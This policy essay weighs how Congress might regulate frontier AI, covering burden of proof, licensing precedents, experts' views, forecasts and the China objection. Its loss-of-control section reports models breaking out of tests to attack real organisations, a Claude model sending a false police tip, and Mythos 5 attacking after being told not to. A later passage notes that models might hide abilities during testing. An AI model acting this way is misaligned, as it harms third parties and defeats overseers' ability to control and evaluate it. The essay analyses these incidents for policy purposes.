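If the evidence puts Tamarack's risk between 0.5% and 8%, whether Northmoor can sell it may depend on who has the burden of proof. Northmoor could not sell it under a licence that required the company to show that the risk was below 4%, but could under a release ban that required the state to show that the risk was above 4%.

For emergency orders, FRONTIER puts the burden on the government, but the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define.

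The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for judging imminent risk. A final order must include a technical assessment that applies those methods, but only if the Secretary has published them. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods, with sensitive details removed.

The right burden of proof depends partly on the cost of each mistake. In the $20 billion example, permanently blocking a model with a 1% risk would lose $15 billion in expected net benefit, while releasing one with a 5% risk would lead to an expected net loss of $5 billion. Blocking too many models can therefore be a serious error, and these figures don't count the patients whom a better security tool might have protected.

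A short delay is much cheaper. Suppose the model would be useful for two years and is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 5% risk. Releasing it now has an expected value of $5 billion. If a three-month test could reveal which risk was correct, officials could release the safer model and block the other. The expected value would then rise to about $6.6 billion, even though the delay would take up an eighth of the model's useful life. If the test could not distinguish between the two risks, the delay would lower the expected value by about $600 million.

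This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer for a limited time, while someone is running a test that could change the decision, but not while the model is just waiting in a queue. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights should have to prove more.

Officials may worry more about approving a dangerous model than about blocking a useful one. If a model helped to kill 200 people, the public would know who had approved it, but few would notice the attacks that a blocked model might have prevented. Companies have the opposite bias, since they collect the profits from a release and may never pay for most of the harm.

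### Drug approval and nuclear licensing

American drug companies and nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator before they start selling or operating, and the burden of proof is on them. Sexton cites both as precedents for vetting AI, but such approval can be slow. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a sunscreen ingredient years after Europeans and Asians had begun using it.

Drug regulators can measure danger more easily than AI regulators could. A company can give a pill to thousands of people and count the side effects, and the pill won't act differently because it is being tested. The comparison with drugs works better for common harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, than for a disaster that might happen once or never.

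Nuclear regulators assess the risk of rare disasters by estimating how often each pump, valve and backup generator fails, then combining the figures to calculate the chance of a serious accident. One American benchmark is less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. AI testers have no comparable failure rates for a model's safeguards, and attackers look for the combination of failures that the calculation missed.

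Drug companies and nuclear operators pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their applications. A similar fee for frontier developers would be easy to adopt and could raise CAISI's budget without letting any company choose its own examiner.

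## Are the dangers years or decades away?

People who call it too early to regulate frontier AI can mean four different things:

- The catastrophic dangers are decades away, if they are real at all.
- Nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule.
- A rule written now would cost more than it saves.
- AI already harms people in more ordinary ways, and lawmakers should deal with those harms first.

Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would show that a danger has arrived, but not that a release ban is the right response. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years could still think Congress would write a bad law.

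### What the critics said then and say now

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded Google Brain and the education company DeepLearning.AI, has made versions of all four claims. He told senators in his 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he saw no "plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction". He compared rules for large models to rules for powerful electric motors. A motor can drive a blender or a machine in a weapons laboratory, so he wanted Congress to regulate applications, such as medical devices and weapons. He also warned that licensing would protect big companies from open-source rivals, and that talk of extinction might distract Congress from products that were already risky.

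A year later he used the motor example again in TIME to argue against SB 1047. He wrote that no developer could guarantee that nobody would misuse its technology. That is true, but by then the bill required reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee.

Ng has since softened his position. In June 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that Anthropic's Mythos had created a "legitimate risk" of cyberattacks, and he called the White House's order on voluntary testing a reasonable compromise. He still dismisses the extinction warnings as science fiction and a publicity campaign to shape regulation, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). He now argues mainly against burdensome rules, writing that "often, no regulation will be better than over-regulation." Many states make people train for hundreds of hours before they can braid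 hair for money, and he fears that a small but real danger will lead to the same kind of rule for AI.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs, called the debate about existential risk "very premature", CoinGeek reported. He compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines in the 1920s, before anyone had built a jet. The history of aviation gives his argument little support, because the Air Commerce Act of 1926 already had the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. When the first jet flew in 1939, American officials had a system they could extend to jets.

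LeCun has changed his mind less than Ng. When asked whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). But at the United Nations in 2026, he said only that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years (transcript in Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026). A federal law could easily take that long to start working, so his prediction is compatible with writing one now.

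LeCun compared AI to jets again that October. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes him as saying that building AI is safer than building jets if developers follow proper safety standards. He meant this as an argument against slowing down. But aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a jet, so supporters of licensing could use the same comparison.

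Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, has mostly argued for putting present harms first. "I'm more concerned about the risks that are here and now," she said in Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*. In 2024 she warned that SB 1047 would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. She still supported some rules, and later helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53.

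Fei-Fei Li's priorities have barely changed. In Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), an interview published in Chinese, she worries about deepfakes, jobs and teachers whom the technology is leaving behind. In August she also warned that a public backlash against AI threatened technological progress worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026). The chip company AMD has since announced that it will buy her company, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion. Ng, LeCun and the executives who have asked for a slowdown also run AI businesses, so nobody's financial interests settle the argument.

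Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the market and the courts are the best safeguards, because people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). This reasoning works for a customer whose agent deletes the wrong files, but not for a gang that wants to attack a hospital, because the gang would want a model that did what it asked.

### Those who wanted rules early

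Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That month Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Both backed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that they were still deeply concerned in October 2026.

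Bengio's best argument is the evidence dilemma, which Singer and colleagues also describe and which does not depend on a date. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the version in the international safety report he chairs, which says early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". He therefore concedes much of what critics say about the difficulty of writing a good rule, but disagrees with them about what to do in the meantime.

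Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, adds that companies cannot solve the problem by being careful. In February 2026 he said he believed the head of every leading AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive (Fortune (2026)). If he is right, waiting for more evidence also means leaving companies in a race their leaders want to stop.

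### What 2026 showed about each danger

Whether the dangers are distant depends a lot on which danger someone has in mind.

| Danger | Have models shown the ability? | Have they caused harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, though apparently below the scale that bills call catastrophic |
| Biological weapon | In part | No known attack |
| Loss of control | In part | Yes, on a small scale |

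### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

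The breach figures support the same conclusion. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Investigators think many of these breaches involved AI, but the figures do not show how many would have happened without it.

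The British agency also found that although the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, they used familiar methods, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. None of these reports describes a single attack that killed more than 50 people or did $1 billion in damage, so a law that covers only catastrophes might not have applied to any of the harm these attacks did.

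Ng argued in 2023 that better tools for finding flaws would favour defenders, because defenders could repair the flaws. He allowed for one exception, in which a hostile state attacks a regional bank that has no comparable tools. The exception now looks more important than he expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix at that point.

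Defenders may still win in the long run. Ng now argues that governments should shorten the period in which attackers can find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The evidence supports him, and it also gives officials a reason to delay the release of some models so that defenders have time to fix flaws.

If LeCun is right about what today's models can do, hacking is a poor example of a distant danger. He told the United Nations audience that language models are "only smart in two areas", coding and mathematics. A model that is good at coding already has much of the skill needed to break into a computer.

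### Biological weapons

The critics have a better case here. Ng pointed out that a chatbot can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. He thought the same was true of making a biological weapon, which takes laboratory skill and many steps.

The 2025 trial with novices partly supports him, because it did not establish that AI helped people finish the main tasks. But the novices used models now well over a year old, and the September biosecurity review reported that newer ones can guide a user through recovering a live virus, which is one difficult step towards a weapon. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can take a novice through every step, and there is no known biological attack in which AI helped.

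Ng also proposed that drug companies' ability to create many new cures quickly and cheaply could serve as an early warning. He expected them to reach that point before a poorly funded terrorist could use AI to make a dangerous organism. This order is plausible because drug companies have more money and better laboratories. But they have to spend years on trials to prove that a drug is safe, and a terrorist does not, so waiting for approved cures could delay the warning until years too late. Officials would do better to watch how quickly laboratories can produce promising drug candidates.

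### Loss of control

In 2026 models got out of tests and attacked real organisations, including Hugging Face in July. Other incidents were much smaller. Anthropic reported in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. One Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

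LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents were doing what people had asked, and that OpenAI's test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right that a better environment would have stopped the break-in. But in the British experiments, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after researchers had told it not to, which fits less well with his description of the agents.

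If these incidents are "totally preventable", as LeCun says, a rule against them should be fairly easy to write. Congress could require developers to seal off dangerous tests and monitor them. So his argument that the danger is exaggerated weakens the claim that nobody knows what to require.

None of this shows that a model could stay out of human control for long. The companies stopped these incidents, and the International AI Safety Report found no such ability in the models of 2025.

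Ng estimated a chance below 0.1% that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, under 1% that other AI systems would fail to stop it, and under 1% that it would gain the means to do it. Multiplied together, these estimates put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below one in ten million over a century.

He offered this as an illustration, and the method is useful because it makes people say which step they doubt. But the result is very sensitive to the probabilities chosen. With 1% for the first step and 10% for each of the others, it is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than his. One of his reasons for a low first number was that AI systems already know people want them to obey the law. But knowing what people want is not enough to prevent harm, since Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that its attack would harm a real person and attacked anyway.

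His estimate also concerns extinction, while most of the bills cover harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone could agree that the chance of extinction is one in ten million and still expect a disaster of that smaller size within a few years.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

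In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

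Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation during a November debate, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes better than any human expert.

Patel expects faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

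METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured recent progress but did not forecast when the dangers might arrive. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The finding also covers only one company and the kind of task that is easiest to measure.

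These forecasts don't cover when a model could help someone shut down a hospital. A model only needs to be good at hacking to do that, and some models already are. It doesn't have to outperform accountants, lawyers and architects. Critics therefore can't use the 2050 figure to show that cyberattacks are far off. The figure is more relevant to dangers that require very broad abilities, such as a model that could run its own factories and defeat every attempt to stop it.

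A forecaster can have a late median date and still see a serious risk in the next few years. Erdil's median forecast is that full automation is 14 years away, but he gives a one-in-five chance of something very dramatic happening within about two years.

### When a law could start to bind

If Congress passed a licensing bill in December 2027 and the president signed it, most of it would bind developers from June 2029, assuming the 18-month delay that the SAFE draft proposes.

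| Forecast | Date | A law that binds in June 2029 would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: AI matches the best AI researchers | About late 2028 | Several months too late |
| Erdil: intelligence explosion | 20% chance before 2029 | Too late, if it happens |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | At most about 18 months ahead |
| Erdil: full automation | 2040 (median) | About 11 years ahead |
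| Superforecasters: AI beats top professionals in non-physical work | 2047 (median) | About 18 years ahead |
| Experts: the same milestone | 2050 (median) | About 21 years ahead |

June 2029 is 30 months away. If AI kept improving at the doubled pace METR found, developers would make as much progress by then as they would have made in five years at the 2024–25 rate. A law that Congress wrote for the models of 2027 might not suit the models of 2029.

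This timetable is also fairly optimistic. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a light disclosure law, until September 2025. The article criticised Amodei for wanting transparency first and stricter rules later while expecting powerful AI within one or two years. He has since asked for much stronger legislation.

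*Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that in September 2026 some experts feared the chance to regulate would be lost before the midterm elections. The Democrats' victory has partly restored that chance, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If he vetoed this bill and his successor signed it in March 2029, the same delay would mean it started in September 2030. That could be after Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field.

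Congress could shorten the wait by phasing in the law. An emergency power can take effect on the day the president signs the bill, because it needs few detailed rules. Testing could begin after six months and licensing after 18. On Patel's forecast, Congress would regulate too late if it waited until 2029 to start writing the law, though someone who expects advanced AI in 2047 can reasonably consider such a fast schedule unnecessary.

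### Acting too late or fixing a bad rule in place

Suppose a law costs the country $3 billion a year in delayed products and paperwork. Suppose also that once dangerous models exist, there is a 2% chance each year of a $500 billion disaster, and that the law would prevent 80% of such disasters. The law would save nothing before dangerous models exist and $8 billion a year in expected harm afterward.

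| | Dangerous models exist | They do not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| With the law | Gain of $5 billion a year | Loss of $3 billion a year |
| Without the law | Expected disasters go unprevented | No cost |

On these invented figures, the law is worth having if the chance that dangerous models exist is above 37.5%, so it can be worth passing even if Congress thinks such models probably don't exist.

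How well the law works matters just as much. If it prevented only 30% of disasters, it would save $3 billion a year and barely cover its cost, even once everyone agreed that the danger had arrived. The strongest form of Ng's worry about over-regulation is that a bad licensing law could cost billions and stop very little.

A cheap law is easier to justify early. If a disclosure rule costs $100 million a year and prevents a tenth of disasters, it pays for itself once there is a 10% chance that dangerous models exist. That supports starting with disclosure and testing, but by the same calculation the stricter law becomes the better choice once the chance is high enough.

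The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone, because Congress can repeal a bad law but nobody can recall published model weights or bring back the dead. However, legislatures seldom repeal laws, and companies that have adapted to a rule may come to favor it because it protects them from new competitors. SB 1047's $100 million threshold could have become hard to change in this way.

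Setting a licensing law to expire after five years unless Congress renewed it would help, but opponents could then end a good law by delaying one vote. For the parts that prevent the worst disasters, a required review seems safer. Officials could adjust the technical tests but not drop them.

### Whether present harms should come first

Ng's point about limited attention is fair, since a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. But in 2026 lawmakers sometimes gave present harms priority, as when Senator Cruz put child safety ahead of a committee meeting on AI.

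Many of the harms also need different people to deal with them. Ng praised the Senate for unanimously passing a bill on deepfake pornography in 2024, and the Federal Trade Commission for its work on fake product reviews. CAISI's weapons specialists could not have helped much with either. Addressing Li's worries about teachers and jobs would mostly take public money and better schools, which a release ban would not provide or prevent.

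Cyberattacks are harder to classify as either a present or a future danger. If an AI agent shuts down a clinic tomorrow, patients will be harmed right away, and the same ability could one day shut down every hospital in a state. A developer that has to test for the larger attack will also learn something about preventing the smaller one.

The argument is strongest when a law about catastrophes would override state laws on ordinary harms, or when legislators treat such a law as a reason to do nothing else, but a ban on releasing dangerous models doesn't have to involve either.

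### Laws that wait for a dangerous ability

Congress could avoid having to predict when the dangers will arrive by passing a law whose strictest duties begin only when a model shows a specified ability. For example, licensing might begin once any model broke into a realistic copy of a hospital network in five of 20 attempts. If the first model to do so came in 2047, developers would pay only for tests until then.

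This is politically attractive because people who disagree about when the danger will arrive could support the same bill. Someone who expects it in 2050 should expect the licence requirement not to take effect until about then. California briefly considered a weaker version in July 2025, when the Assembly committee wanted developers to set their own capability thresholds under SB 53 and to disclose when a model passed one and what they had done about it.

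Congress would have to create the regulator before any model passed the test. If it waited until then, and the regulator took 18 months to hire staff and write rules, the law would take effect long after the danger appeared. Testing would also have to be compulsory from the start, because otherwise Northmoor could avoid needing a licence by never running the hospital test on Tamarack.

A model might hide its ability or fail a test because the testers gave it the wrong tools, so Congress should not make the stricter duties depend on one score. A theft, an escape or a serious incident could also trigger them. Officials should not be free to ignore a positive result. If the law left the decision entirely to the Commerce Secretary, a reluctant administration could easily avoid bringing the duties into force.

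The test would also have to cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models in private as well as public releases. If the law covered only models on sale, Northmoor could use a dangerous Tamarack for a year to build its successor before it needed a licence.

This design may now make little difference for hacking. Mythos could already turn unknown flaws into a working attack in April 2026, so a sensible threshold for cyberattacks would probably start the licence on the first day. The design suits biological weapons better, because models have some of the relevant abilities but nobody has shown that they have all of them. It would also suit AI that can build its own successor without help, if evaluators inside the companies could see it happening.

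### What withholding a model buys

A release ban may achieve little if someone else soon gives away an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

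Suppose officials block Tamarack on 1 April because it can attack hospitals, and a free model with the same ability appears on 1 October. Hospitals could use those six months to repair their software, especially if Northmoor gave them and their suppliers early access to Tamarack. If they repaired only 4% of the flaws, the delay would have achieved very little. A release ban meant to prevent cyberattacks therefore also needs money and staff for repairs.

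After 1 October the case for the block is much weaker, because attackers could use the free model while many people who defend computers would still be waiting for Tamarack. Officials should have to reconsider a block when a comparable model becomes available, though they might still want stronger safeguards on Tamarack if it was easier to use than the free model.

A delay might last longer than these figures suggest, because followers learn partly from the models that leading companies release. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It had found more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Batch. The same issue describes a grey market where resellers offer access to Claude in China for as little as 10% of the usual price. If Tamarack never went on sale,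 rivals couldn't train on its answers this way and would have to reach the same ability through their own research. Nobody knows how much longer that would take.

Developers of open models can also reduce some of the danger themselves. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far more capable than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

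LeCun thinks restrictions on open models are the greater danger. In his United Nations speech he compared them to limits on the printing press, and warned that a few American and Chinese companies could end up controlling most of what people read. That would be a serious harm, and his argument is stronger the more models a ban covers. A ban only on models that failed a test for dangerous abilities would still allow most open models. But if every new frontier model failed, countries that cannot afford to build their own would depend on those few companies for the best AI.

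### The objection about China

Opponents of strict rules often say that China would take the lead while American companies waited for permission. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in February 2025 that the AI future would be won "by building" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry (PBS, 2025). By September 2026, Vance was saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

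How much a review would shrink the American lead depends on whether it delays development or only release. If American companies are three months ahead and every release has to wait 60 days, their lead in products on sale would shrink to about a month, and a 90-day review could remove it. That would hurt sales abroad. But the delays would not add up from one model to the next, because companies could keep training and testing while they waited. Their lead in development would stay at three months, and the government could still use an unreleased model for defence.

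The objection is much stronger against rules that slow development itself. If the United States limited how fast its models could improve and China did not, China would catch up and then take the lead. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill has this problem, and SAFE's growth limits could have it too. Such rules need either an agreement with China or a US lead so large that the country could give up part of it.

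An agreement would be hard to get. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the American companies' proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". American business is also divided. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, have disagreed about China and open models all year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

The race also gives the United States a reason to vet its own models. A Chinese developer can learn from an American model as soon as it goes on sale, and can download it if the company publishes the weights. Releasing Tamarack early would bring Northmoor more customers, but it could also help Chinese developers.

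A US hospital needs secure computers whatever Congress does about Tamarack, because it would still be exposed to any dangerous model that a Chinese company published.
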